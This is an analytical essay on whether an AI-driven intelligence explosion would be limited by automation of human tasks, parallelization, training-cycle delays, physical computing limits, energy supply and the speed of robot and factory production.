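An explosion that continues on fixed chips therefore has to meet two conditions. As in the equation for r, λ measures how strongly progress responds to research effort, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that each 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and reduces the share of tasks that need people by μ%. The conditions are:

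- **Efficiency:** λη/β > 1. Each doubling of all the research done so far has to more than double the AI labour that the chips supply.
- **Capability:** λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1. Each doubling has to more than double the amount of research that would be possible if AI labour were unlimited and only the human tasks held it back.

To meet the capability condition with Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, each doubling of the research done so far has to remove at least 24% of the remaining human tasks. If the tasks could not substitute for each other at all (σ = 0), each doubling would have to remove half of them.

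Tadepalli estimates the rate from METR's measurements of the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Combining these figures with the growth of research staff gives:

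| Condition | Estimate (must exceed 1) | 95% interval | Share of simulations that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, so slow efficiency gains seem more likely to prevent an explosion than the remaining human tasks do. But estimates of those gains differ widely. One of Tadepalli's four sources puts the gains that do not depend on larger training runs at only about 9% a year, which would lower the efficiency figure from 1.07 to about 0.1. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, and his model leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

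The capability estimate also assumes that tasks resist automation only because they are long. A regulator's approval may be hard to automate because the law requires a human signature, and longer time horizons would not change that. METR's 96 test tasks are an imperfect sample of research work. If very long tasks were more common, each doubling of the horizon would automate less. Even at the bottom of Tadepalli's range for this effect, the capability figure would be about 1.4.

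If people always had to do 1% of the tasks, the capability condition would eventually fail and progress could not keep accelerating. Even then, the laboratory could do up to 100 times as much research as its people alone if σ were 0, and up to 10,000 times as much if σ were 0.5. These ceilings assume that the whole research staff could move to the remaining tasks and divide them up without slowing one another down.

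### Dividing research among many workers

Even if AI could do every task, extra AI researchers would help only if they could work in parallel. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with ordinary production. A company can double its output by doubling its factories, workers and materials and doing the same thing twice, but two research teams that write the same paper achieve hardly more than one.

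Standard growth models allow for some duplicated effort, but they set no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. If λ is 0.5, for example, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, finds the lack of a limit implausible. He gives the example of engineers trying to lower production costs at a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to identify, implement and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once, so the factory could use more engineers.

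Trammell calls tools like this *parallelization technology*. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents, which Anthropic has developed, is another example. The amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer:

effective research = min(research inputs, the amount that can work usefully in parallel).

Under the minimum rule, the scarcer of research inputs and parallelization technology limits progress. Trammell thinks research inputs have usually been scarcer because parallelization technology improved fast enough to keep up with them. That could change if automation suddenly supplied millions of researchers.

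He distinguishes three cases. Suppose each doubling of technology takes twice as much research as the last, and that automation makes research inputs grow fourfold with each doubling. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the outcome depends on how quickly the capacity for parallel work grows:

| Parallel capacity | Growth with each doubling of technology | Months for successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
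| Keeps up with research inputs | 4 times | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, … |
| Grows faster than technology but slower than inputs | 3 times | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6, … |
| Grows only as fast as technology | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12, … |

In the first two rows, growth explodes after 24 and 36 months. In the third, automation may have raised the growth rate, but the rate then stays constant. If parallel capacity grew more slowly than technology, each doubling would take longer than the last.

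Historical estimates of r, the returns to research effort, cannot show which row applies, because they come from a period when parallel capacity probably kept up with the number of researchers. In this model, a value below 1 would still rule out an explosion, but a value above 1 would not guarantee one. Trammell expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but he thinks the usual argument for it, and especially for its timing, is incomplete.

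The strict minimum probably overstates the limit, as it did for plants. Extra researchers who cannot all work separately could still check one another's results or try riskier ideas, so adding them would still help somewhat.

### Coordination among AI researchers

A million researchers are useful only if they make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. AI systems have some large advantages here, because they can share code and experiment logs without years of training, and new copies can start with everything the existing ones know. Trammell expects a large one-off increase in how many researchers can work together, but that number would still be limited.

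Copies of an AI system tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers could train AI systems to think differently from one another, and he expects AI teams eventually to be more varied than human ones.

A smaller number of AI systems with better judgement about which experiments to run could also speed up research, and they would need less coordination than many copies. Most models of an intelligence explosion rely on growing numbers of researchers, so the limit on what extra copies can achieve affects them most.

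### Steps that have to wait

Better coordination cannot shorten a chain of calculations in which each one needs the result of the last. Training an AI model is such a chain, because each step processes some data and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, and the next step uses the adjusted parameters. Additional chips can run more experiments at once and process more data in each step, but they cannot carry out a step before the previous one has finished.

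Trying every possible model at once would not work either. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Trammell calculates that a device storing all of them with today's technology would be far too big for light to have crossed it since the universe began.

The main step of this kind in AI research is the training run for a new frontier model, which can take three months or more. If each generation of AI researchers took three months to train, there would be four generations a year, and each would have to improve software about 18-fold to reach Davidson's threshold of five orders of magnitude in a year. With a one-month cycle, each would need to improve it only 2.6-fold.

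Existing AI systems can keep finding improvements while the next model trains, so training time delays only the part of the feedback that depends on having better researchers. Laboratories also have several ways to shorten the delay:

- **Train the same model with less compute.** If algorithms become ten times as efficient, a 90-day run takes nine days. But a laboratory that uses the gain to train a better model for another 90 days has not shortened the cycle.
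- **Improve a finished model.** Better tools or more reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without repeating the main training run.
- **Use faster chips.** These shorten each calculation, but someone has to design and manufacture them.
- **Start runs more often.** A laboratory could start a run every month with a third of its chips on each. It would release models more often, but each would have less compute behind it and would still use methods chosen three months before.

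With most of these options, developers give up something, such as model size or the freedom to redesign the model from scratch. Whether the cycle could fall to weeks or days depends largely on how much of the improvement they can get without a full training run.

Ord shows that, in theory, growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time, meaning the length of each cycle, quickly approaches zero. Growth can still be extremely fast if it doesn't. Suppose every generation takes three months, and successive generations improve the technology by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. The technology improves about a thousandfold in the first year and, if the pattern continues, another 67-millionfold in the second. But this requires the factors to keep growing. If each generation only doubled the technology, growth would be an ordinary exponential, with a 16-fold improvement every year.

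Ord expects faster-than-exponential progress to end when developers can no longer shorten the development cycle. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* likewise finds that once research is fast enough, the length of that cycle limits how quickly AI progress can amplify itself. In its model, increasing research difficulty can also end the acceleration, even after AI progress has been amplifying itself for a time.

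### Testing how far extra agents help

Trammell wrote in July 2026 that researchers had barely studied how quickly parallelization technology improves. He proposes giving groups of AI agents of different sizes the same problem for the same length of time, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. Researchers could see at what group size additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. They could then repeat the test with better coordination software to see whether larger groups had become useful.

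A larger group also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so its results would show diminishing returns even if the agents coordinated perfectly. An experiment could separate the two effects by comparing 10 agents working for 100 hours with 100 agents working for 10 hours, so that both groups put in 1,000 agent-hours, and giving both the same total compute for experiments. If the larger group achieved less, the likely reason would be poor coordination or too little time for experiments that depend on earlier results. Giving the larger group better coordination software, but no more time, would then help show which was the cause.

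## How far AI is from physical limits

If no shortage of chips, people or coordination ended an intelligence explosion, physics eventually would. How soon depends on which of three ceilings AI would meet:

- A law of nature, such as the speed of light, limits every machine that anyone could build.
- Each kind of technology also has its own best case, which is usually lower. The best possible silicon transistor uses far more energy than the laws of physics require.
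- People have only so much energy and material with which to build and run machines.

The limits of AI also differ from those of technology in general. The best gas-fired power stations already turn more than 60% of their fuel's energy into electricity, so no designer, however intelligent, could double their output from the same fuel. Other technologies might still improve a lot after AI itself stopped improving.

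### An estimate in three parts

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a short Forethought note by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, is the best-known estimate of how much further AI itself can improve. It measures the distance in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute and excludes regulation and other human obstacles.

| Source of improvement | Room | Basis |
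|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 OOMs | 5 to learn as efficiently as a person, and 4 to 10 more beyond that |
| Chip efficiency | About 6 OOMs | About 2 with present technology, and the rest up to a thermodynamic limit |
| Chip production | About 5 OOMs, or 14 | 5 with energy captured on Earth, and 9 more with the Sun's whole output |

Better software alone could therefore raise effective compute by 12 orders of magnitude, and software and chip design together by 18. Adding more chips brings the total to 23 using energy captured on Earth, or 32 using all the Sun's energy. An earlier version of the note allowed 13 for software, which made every total one higher. The note's estimates are explicitly rough, and some of the inputs are much less well supported than others.

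### Software and the human brain

The software estimate starts from the computation a person does while growing up, which Forethought puts at 10²⁴ operations. A brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 32 years to do this. The note then assumes that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations, and that each operation of the finished model would be as useful as a brain operation. People would then learn 100,000 times as efficiently as GPT-6, which gives the 5 OOMs.

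Nobody knows how many operations per second it would take to match a brain. The gap would be 7 OOMs if the figure were 10¹³ and 3 OOMs if it were 10¹⁷. The comparison also leaves out evolution, which is why brains already have a structure suited to learning at birth, whereas a model normally starts training from random numbers. Developers might need a lot of compute to find an equally good starting point, but they would only need to find it once.

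Forethought's figure for GPT-6 was too high. It assumed that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Each GPT release had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, but GPT-5 broke the pattern, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, puts its training at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about a hundredth of the amount Forethought assumed, which reduces the gap with human learning from five orders of magnitude to three.

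Some other leading models probably used even less training compute. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). For those models, the gap is less than two orders of magnitude.

A training run of 10²⁹ operations is still some way off. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects that by the end of 2027 Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will be able to do 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from Epoch AI, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At that rate, the site would need about 22 months for a single run of 10²⁹.

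None of this lowers the limit itself. If GPT-6 Astra is as capable as the GPT-6 that Forethought had in mind, then two of the five OOMs have either been used up or never existed. But how it compares with a person depends on the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems far beyond most people. For such work, a model that only matched an ordinary person would take less compute to train, so the gap would be smaller still. The gap would be larger for any skill that people still learn better than the model does.

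*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) attributes the other 4 to 10 OOMs to improvements on the brain itself. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them little. Brains also have to fit inside skulls and run on food, and evolution found their design by blind search. The large differences in ability between people, whose brains are much alike, suggest that better designs exist.

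These are good reasons to think that the brain is not the limit, but they don't produce a number. Davidson explained in a comment that the numbers came from asking various people to guess the size of the gains and then having others review the results. He called the estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that the range should be much wider. Using GPT-6 Astra's training compute, the range for software becomes 7 to 13 OOMs, with a midpoint of 10.

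### Landauer's limit

The chip estimate has a firmer basis. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat:

heat per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a joule pays for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Colder chips could erase more bits per joule, but on Earth even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy they saved.

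Forethought converts this limit into arithmetic operations. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping an 8-bit answer turns 16 bits into 8, so it erases at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, so the limit is about 3 million times higher, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

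Ordinary circuits could not get that far, because at the minimum energy random heat would keep flipping the bits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times that energy, which reduces the room for improvement to between 4.5 and 5.5 OOMs. The assumption of ten erasures per operation is also optimistic, since a processor can discard as much as one bit per logic gate in each clock cycle, according to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016). A simple 8-bit multiplier has 64 AND gates, plus the gates that add up their outputs. If each operation erased 100 bits instead of ten, the room for improvement would shrink by another OOM.

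Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS, the kind of circuit in nearly all present chips, can reach at most 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. Forethought's 2 OOMs come from this estimate. Much of the difficulty is in the wires. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules, four times as much as a 16-bit operation. Transistors use less energy as they shrink, but a centimetre of wire takes about as much energy to charge as it did a decade or two ago, and a modern chip contains kilometres of it. Spreading the wires out would help, but signals would then have to travel farther, and even light covers only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of an Nvidia H100.

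The estimate is uncertain by at least a factor of ten. For the transistors alone, the range is 3.3 × 10¹⁴ to 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief* that operations per joule are also an imperfect measure of progress, because chips can get much better at running AI models than their raw speed suggests.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate loses some, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A NOT gate loses none, because the output determines the input. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that every computation can be built from lossless operations, as Lloyd recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*.

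The Toffoli gate can compute AND without erasing its inputs. It takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. But leftover bits pile up over a computation. To clear them, a reversible computer copies out the answer and then runs the whole computation backwards, which roughly doubles the work.

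The hardware also has to recover the energy in each charge instead of letting it turn into heat, which means moving the charge slowly. Running such a circuit at half the speed roughly halves the heat lost per operation, but doing the same work in the same time then takes twice as many chips. Reversible computing could therefore get below Landauer's limit, but it would need much more hardware. Ho and colleagues leave it out of their estimate because it would require a substantial redesign of the devices.

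The limits that would remain are extremely high. Quantum mechanics allows a computer with energy E to perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" that turned its entire mass into energy for computing, and got 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. That is about 4,000 times the number of bits the Sun's entire output could erase each second at room temperature. Lloyd stresses that nobody may ever reach such limits. Energy supply or chip design would constrain any AI system people could plausibly build long before these limits did.

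### Energy for more chips

Forethought estimates that AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025. Raising this share to between 10% and 30% would be a hundredfold increase, or 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the world now uses, which brings the total increase to 300,000 times, or a little over 5 OOMs. Collecting all the Sun's light would give a billion times more.

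The figure of 3,000 is too high for present technology. Covering the whole planet with today's solar panels, oceans included, would supply only about 1,000 times current energy use. Rounding down to 5 OOMs happens to correct for this, but nobody is likely to cover the whole planet. Panels on 1% of the Earth's surface, an area about half the size of the Sahara, would supply some ten times current energy use. Combined with a hundredfold increase in AI's share, that makes 3 OOMs instead of 5. AI has also used some of this room for growth since early 2025, because the computing capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

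The estimate counts energy but not materials. If today's AI chips, with their racks and cooling, weigh a million tonnes, then 14 OOMs more of the same equipment would weigh more than the Moon. More efficient chips would do more with each tonne, but engineers don't know how to build anything that would reach the last 9 OOMs, even though the Sun's energy would allow them.

With these more cautious inputs, the totals come out like this:

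| | Forethought's estimate | With the changes above |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 OOMs | 10 |
| Chip efficiency | 6 | 3.5 to 5.5 |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 23 | 16.5 to 18.5 |

Even the lower total is a more than 10¹⁶-fold increase in effective compute. Software is the largest and most uncertain part of it. If the brain were close to the best possible learner, software might have only about 3 OOMs left, and the total would be about 10 or 11 OOMs.

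### Mathematical limits on software

Any given set of chips can run only a finite number of programs, so one of them must be the best. Software therefore has a ceiling, but this argument doesn't show how high it is. Mathematicians can sometimes prove more about a single task. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the *exponent of matrix multiplication* is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that multiplying two large n-by-n tables takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, and that no method can use a smaller power of n. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

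Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in modern AI, but the theorem still leaves room for large theoretical savings. Multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and columns takes 10¹² multiplications with the method taught in schools. Ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 9/4 reduces this to about 10⁹, and an exponent of 2 would have reduced it to 10⁸. For tables of this size, the theorem therefore rules out a further tenfold saving that nobody knew how to make, but leaves open a thousandfold saving over the school method. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) describes a method that achieves the 9/4 exponent. Even so, the thousandfold saving may be out of reach in practice, because such methods can have overheads that outweigh the savings at any realistic size, and Maier does not expect the result to change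 practical computing.

The theorem also covers only exact multiplication of arbitrary tables. It does not limit the gains from doing fewer or smaller multiplications, which make up most of the room for improvement in software. Developers can get these gains by training on better data, using smaller models, skipping the parts of a model that aren't needed for a given question, or accepting approximate answers.

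### What an order of magnitude buys

Improving software by ten orders of magnitude would make a model as good as one trained with today's methods on 10 billion times as much compute. For GPT-6 Astra, that would be a training run of about 10³⁷ operations. Nobody has trained a model at close to that scale, so any claim about what it could do is a guess.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks a millionfold gain, or 6 OOMs, might allow 1,000 times as many copies of an AI system, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. The extra copies and speed account for a factor of 4,000, which leaves a factor of 250 for making each copy more capable. Davidson and Houlden apply this to 30,000 AI systems that match top human experts and think 30 times as fast as people. The result would be 30 million systems thinking 120 times as fast as people. Each would be ahead of the top expert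 by about three times the gap between the top expert and a median one.

More than half of the 6 OOMs in this example go into running more copies at higher speed, which helps less if the copies cannot divide up the work. A laboratory could run fewer but more capable copies, but nobody knows how much capability it would gain for each copy it gave up. Existing models provide only part of the evidence needed to answer this. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it misses the gains from reinforcement learning, which explain much of o3's lead over GPT-4o.

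## Whether an intelligence explosion would reach the limits quickly

Even the more cautious estimate leaves room for a 10¹⁶-fold increase in effective compute. The argument that AI would use up this room within a few years has four premises:

1. AI systems take over AI research.
2. Better software speeds up the search for still better software, until software is close to its ceiling.
3. The resulting AI removes each constraint that comes next, in chip design, factories, robots, energy and experiments.
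4. None of this takes long.

Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument a 41% chance. But a burst of very fast progress requires only the first premise and part of the second.

The answer also depends on whether the limits are those of AI or of technology as a whole. AI reaches its limits when software, chips and energy supply can't improve any further, while technology as a whole does so only when every field has reached its limits, including medicine and particle physics.

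### When AI does the research

The first premise is already partly true, since AI was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with little supervision by August 2026. The rest of the change could come suddenly, as MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. On the trends of early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability fell tenfold each year, while the stock of chips for running models grew 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold each year. If AI supplied a hundredth as much research effort as people, it would match them in about 17 months and supply 25 times as much a year later.

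MacAskill and Moorhouse call this growth 600 times as fast because they divide a yearly increase of 2,400% by one of 4%. Doubling times give a fairer comparison. AI effort would double every 2.6 months and human effort every 18 years, and that ratio of about 80 is still easily enough for their argument.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes AI can do a researcher's whole job. If a few tasks still need a person, that would be a much bigger obstacle to reaching physical limits than to a burst of progress.

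### How long the software would take

MacAskill and Moorhouse think automated software research would be about as likely to keep accelerating as to fade. In their rapid scenario, software improves by nine orders of magnitude in ten years.

Measured from GPT-6 Astra's training compute, software has between 7 and 13 OOMs left before it reaches its limits, with a midpoint of 10. Recent estimates of software progress range from half an OOM to one OOM a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures are near the top of that range, and combine a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency with an informal estimate from Anthropic of another threefold gain from improvements made after the main training run.

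The table shows the time needed at today's pace and at 6 and 32 times that pace. With a fixed stock of chips, unlimited AI labour could multiply the pace by at most about 6 if ρ is −0.4, or about 32 if ρ is −0.2.

| Pace of progress | 13 OOMs, from 0.5 a year | 13 OOMs, from 1 a year | 10 OOMs, from 1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 26 years | 13 years | 10 years |
| 6 times as fast | 4.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |
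| 32 times as fast | 0.8 years | 0.4 years | 0.3 years |

These times assume that the pace jumps immediately and then stays constant, even though ideas get harder to find. Past data suggest that each tenfold improvement in software makes further progress about ten times as hard. The pace would stay constant if each such improvement also let a laboratory run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips, which is close to what Davidson expects.

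Sceptics reply that useful experiments grow in size along with the models, so the number that can be run stays the same. In that case, nothing offsets the rising difficulty. With a 32-fold speed-up from half an OOM a year, the first OOM would take about three months, the second nearly two and a half years and the third 24 years, so the explosion would end far below the ceiling.

In an intermediate case, each OOM takes 20% longer than the one before. All 13 would then take 3 years if the initial speed-up were 32 times, and 16 years if it were 6 times. So the time needed depends at least as much on how quickly research gets harder as on the initial speed-up.

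### A delay that research cannot shorten

Now add a construction project that has to wait for the finished software, such as a factory for chips that the new AI has designed. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the usual time for building power stations and high-tech factories at one to three years, leaving out permits. With 13 OOMs of software progress from a base of 0.5 a year, followed by three years of construction, the totals are:

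| Pace of software progress | Software | Construction | Total | Share spent on construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 26 years | 3 years | 29 years | 10% |
| 6 times as fast | 4.3 years | 3 years | 7.3 years | 41% |
| 32 times as fast | 0.8 years | 3 years | 3.8 years | 79% |
| Unlimited | 0 years | 3 years | 3 years | 100% |

Once software research is running at 32 times today's pace, doubling its speed again would save about five months, while building the factory in one year instead of three would save two years.

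Builders could start on the factory before the software was finished, but the factory would then make chips of an older design. Reaching the limits of chip technology would probably take several generations of chips, because engineers learn things from each generation that they need for the next. If each generation needed a factory that took three years to build, four generations would take 12 years, even with AI finishing every design in an afternoon.

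### When thinking is no longer scarce

The idea of a bottleneck supports both sides of this debate. If a shortage of thinking limits progress now, abundant AI will cause a jump, and then something else will become the limit. The size of the jump depends on the slack in the other inputs, not on how intelligent the AI becomes. For example, a field might have enough researchers for one project a month, enough equipment for five and enough patients for eight. Unlimited AI would raise its output from one project a month to five. Smarter AI would then add nothing until somebody bought more equipment, and after that the supply of patients would limit the field to eight.

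In Magnus Vinding's model of growth, human thinking is one important constraint among many, along with energy, manufacturing and specialised tools. He expects little slack in the others, as if there were enough equipment for 1.2 projects instead of five. He points out that computers have been far better than people at arithmetic and memory for decades, yet world economic growth fell from above 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. He also notes that growth would have stopped in 1950 if combustion engines or telecommunications had disappeared.

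Engines could be essential to growth even if more of them would not have raised it, like the nitrogen in the grain field. The fall in growth is better evidence, although it had other causes, such as slower population growth. It suggests that machines with superhuman ability at some tasks do not speed up growth much while people still do the rest. It is weaker evidence about AI that can do all the thinking.

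The third premise requires more than one jump, because AI also has to remove the next constraint. This is easiest where the constraint is a lack of good designs, as it partly is for chips. It is harder where progress requires building many factories or waiting for an experiment.

### Robots that build robots

An *industrial explosion* is a rapid and sustained rise in the growth of physical production, driven by machines that build more machines. Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide it into three stages:

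- **AI directs human workers.** If workers became twice as productive, firms ran three times as well and twice as many people did manual work, output would rise roughly tenfold.
- **Robots replace the workers.** Robots and automated factories would build more of themselves, at first doubling in number about once a year.
- **Very small machines copy themselves.** The doubling time might fall to weeks or days. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days.

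The tenfold gain looks optimistic, since twice as many workers would also need more tools and buildings. Animals such as fruit flies show that physics allows complex things to copy themselves quickly. But fruit flies cannot make computer chips, and nobody knows how to design a machine that could both make chips and copy itself that quickly.

The yearly doubling has better evidence. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government tables from 2017 that record what 402 industries buy from one another, along with data on the equipment and buildings each industry owns. If $100 billion of factories, power stations and robots can produce another $100 billion of the same things in a year, after replacing whatever wears out, the stock doubles in a year. Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 methods could double its output about once a year, or in well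 under two years after allowing for construction time.

Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. More factories would help little without workers to run them, but robots would remove that constraint. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

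Binder also argues that if robots could not do one task in 20, workers could move to those tasks from all the others, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is the same arithmetic as for partial automation, and it requires that people can retrain and move. Binder expects someone to automate the last tasks by then, but the calculation does not show that this will happen.

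Regulation could slow the expansion, but Binder thinks competition between countries would make the expansion very hard to stop, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer. Minerals are a small part of costs, so higher mineral prices would slow growth only a little. Oil would run short, and replacing fossil fuels altogether would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

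Growth could start slowly even with a fast doubling time, because the world has few robots to begin with. Binder expects that total output would take several years to double even if AI could do all human cognitive work tomorrow. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

This delay would remain even if robots were very profitable. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour earns back its price in six weeks. Investors would have a strong reason to order such robots, but the number of robots could double in six weeks only if factories could make them that fast.

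### The first few years of robot production

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines which parts and factories would run short first. The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. With unlimited money, building a new factory takes six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. American companies can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months.

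Most components of humanoid robots are plentiful, except for precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Each humanoid needs an estimated six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else bought any. Reducers are therefore likely to be the main bottleneck in an industrial explosion, though not a permanent one, because they are much easier to make than chips.

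Denain and Rivière then imagine that demand soars at the end of 2027. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Billions of people do physical work, so even 10 million robots that each did the work of four people would add little to the total. The estimate assumes that ordinary engineers manage the expansion and leaves out robots that help build robots, and both simplifications would matter more each year.

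Past emergencies give some idea of how much urgency can speed up production. American production of fighter planes grew by 25% a year before the Second World War and then 2.8-fold a year. But the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with government money and wartime urgency.

The cautious estimate was that chip production on Earth could grow a thousandfold, which is ten doublings. At one doubling a year, that growth would take ten years. If engineers learned enough to halve the doubling time after every three doublings, it would take 5.4 years. But if no doubling could take less than eight months, about the time Tesla's Shanghai factory took to produce its first trial cars, it would take 7.7 years.

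AI computing capacity has recently grown faster than this, at about 3.3-fold a year. Part of that growth comes from giving AI a larger share of the world's chip factories and electricity, which cannot continue once AI has most of them. So even if the industrial explosion goes well, it seems that reaching the limits on Earth would take about a decade from when robots can do nearly all the work.

### What limits the value of intelligence

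An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, uses this comparison to argue that people should ask how much extra intelligence helps with each task, and how soon. He lists five things that could limit its value:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
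- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments change slowly, and some methods would harm people.
- **Physical laws.** No one can send a signal faster than light.

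Amodei expects intelligence to get around many of these constraints over time, though not the laws of physics. For instance, AI might develop a cell test that replaces an animal test, or design a better particle accelerator. He thinks that if there were many more talented researchers, they could make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times as often. He estimates that biologists make about one such discovery a year, and that together these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make them, which suggests that skill matters more than waiting for experiments. Some could also have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

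The CRISPR example is good evidence that a shortage of ideas sometimes delays biology. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody can list the ideas that people had promptly but could not test. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of the essay but expects slower progress, arguing that human imperfections, institutions and laws are tighter constraints than Amodei believes.

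### Fewer and better experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss the same problem in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book about the dangers of superhuman AI. They accept that there is a limit. If a shopping trip takes two hours on horseback and one hour in the shop, a car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip from three hours to 72 minutes, making it only 2.5 times as fast.

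They argue that the comparison makes the limit look tighter than it is, because a shopper cannot avoid the hour in the shop by thinking harder, while a researcher can often avoid an experiment that way. Existing data may already contain the answer. A quicker test may be just as good, or one complicated experiment may replace several simple ones. Sometimes engineers can build a device that works whichever theory is right. People behave this way when experiments are expensive. The designers of a space probe take great care to get it right before launch and fit in as many instruments as they can, whereas software engineers release unfinished programs and fix them later.

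They also suggest running many quick, unreliable tests at once. If each test is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority result of 15 tests is right 95% of the time. But if the tests use mice, and a drug affects mice differently from people, all 15 may be wrong. A better mind could notice this risk, but it would still need some evidence from people to find out whether the drug works.

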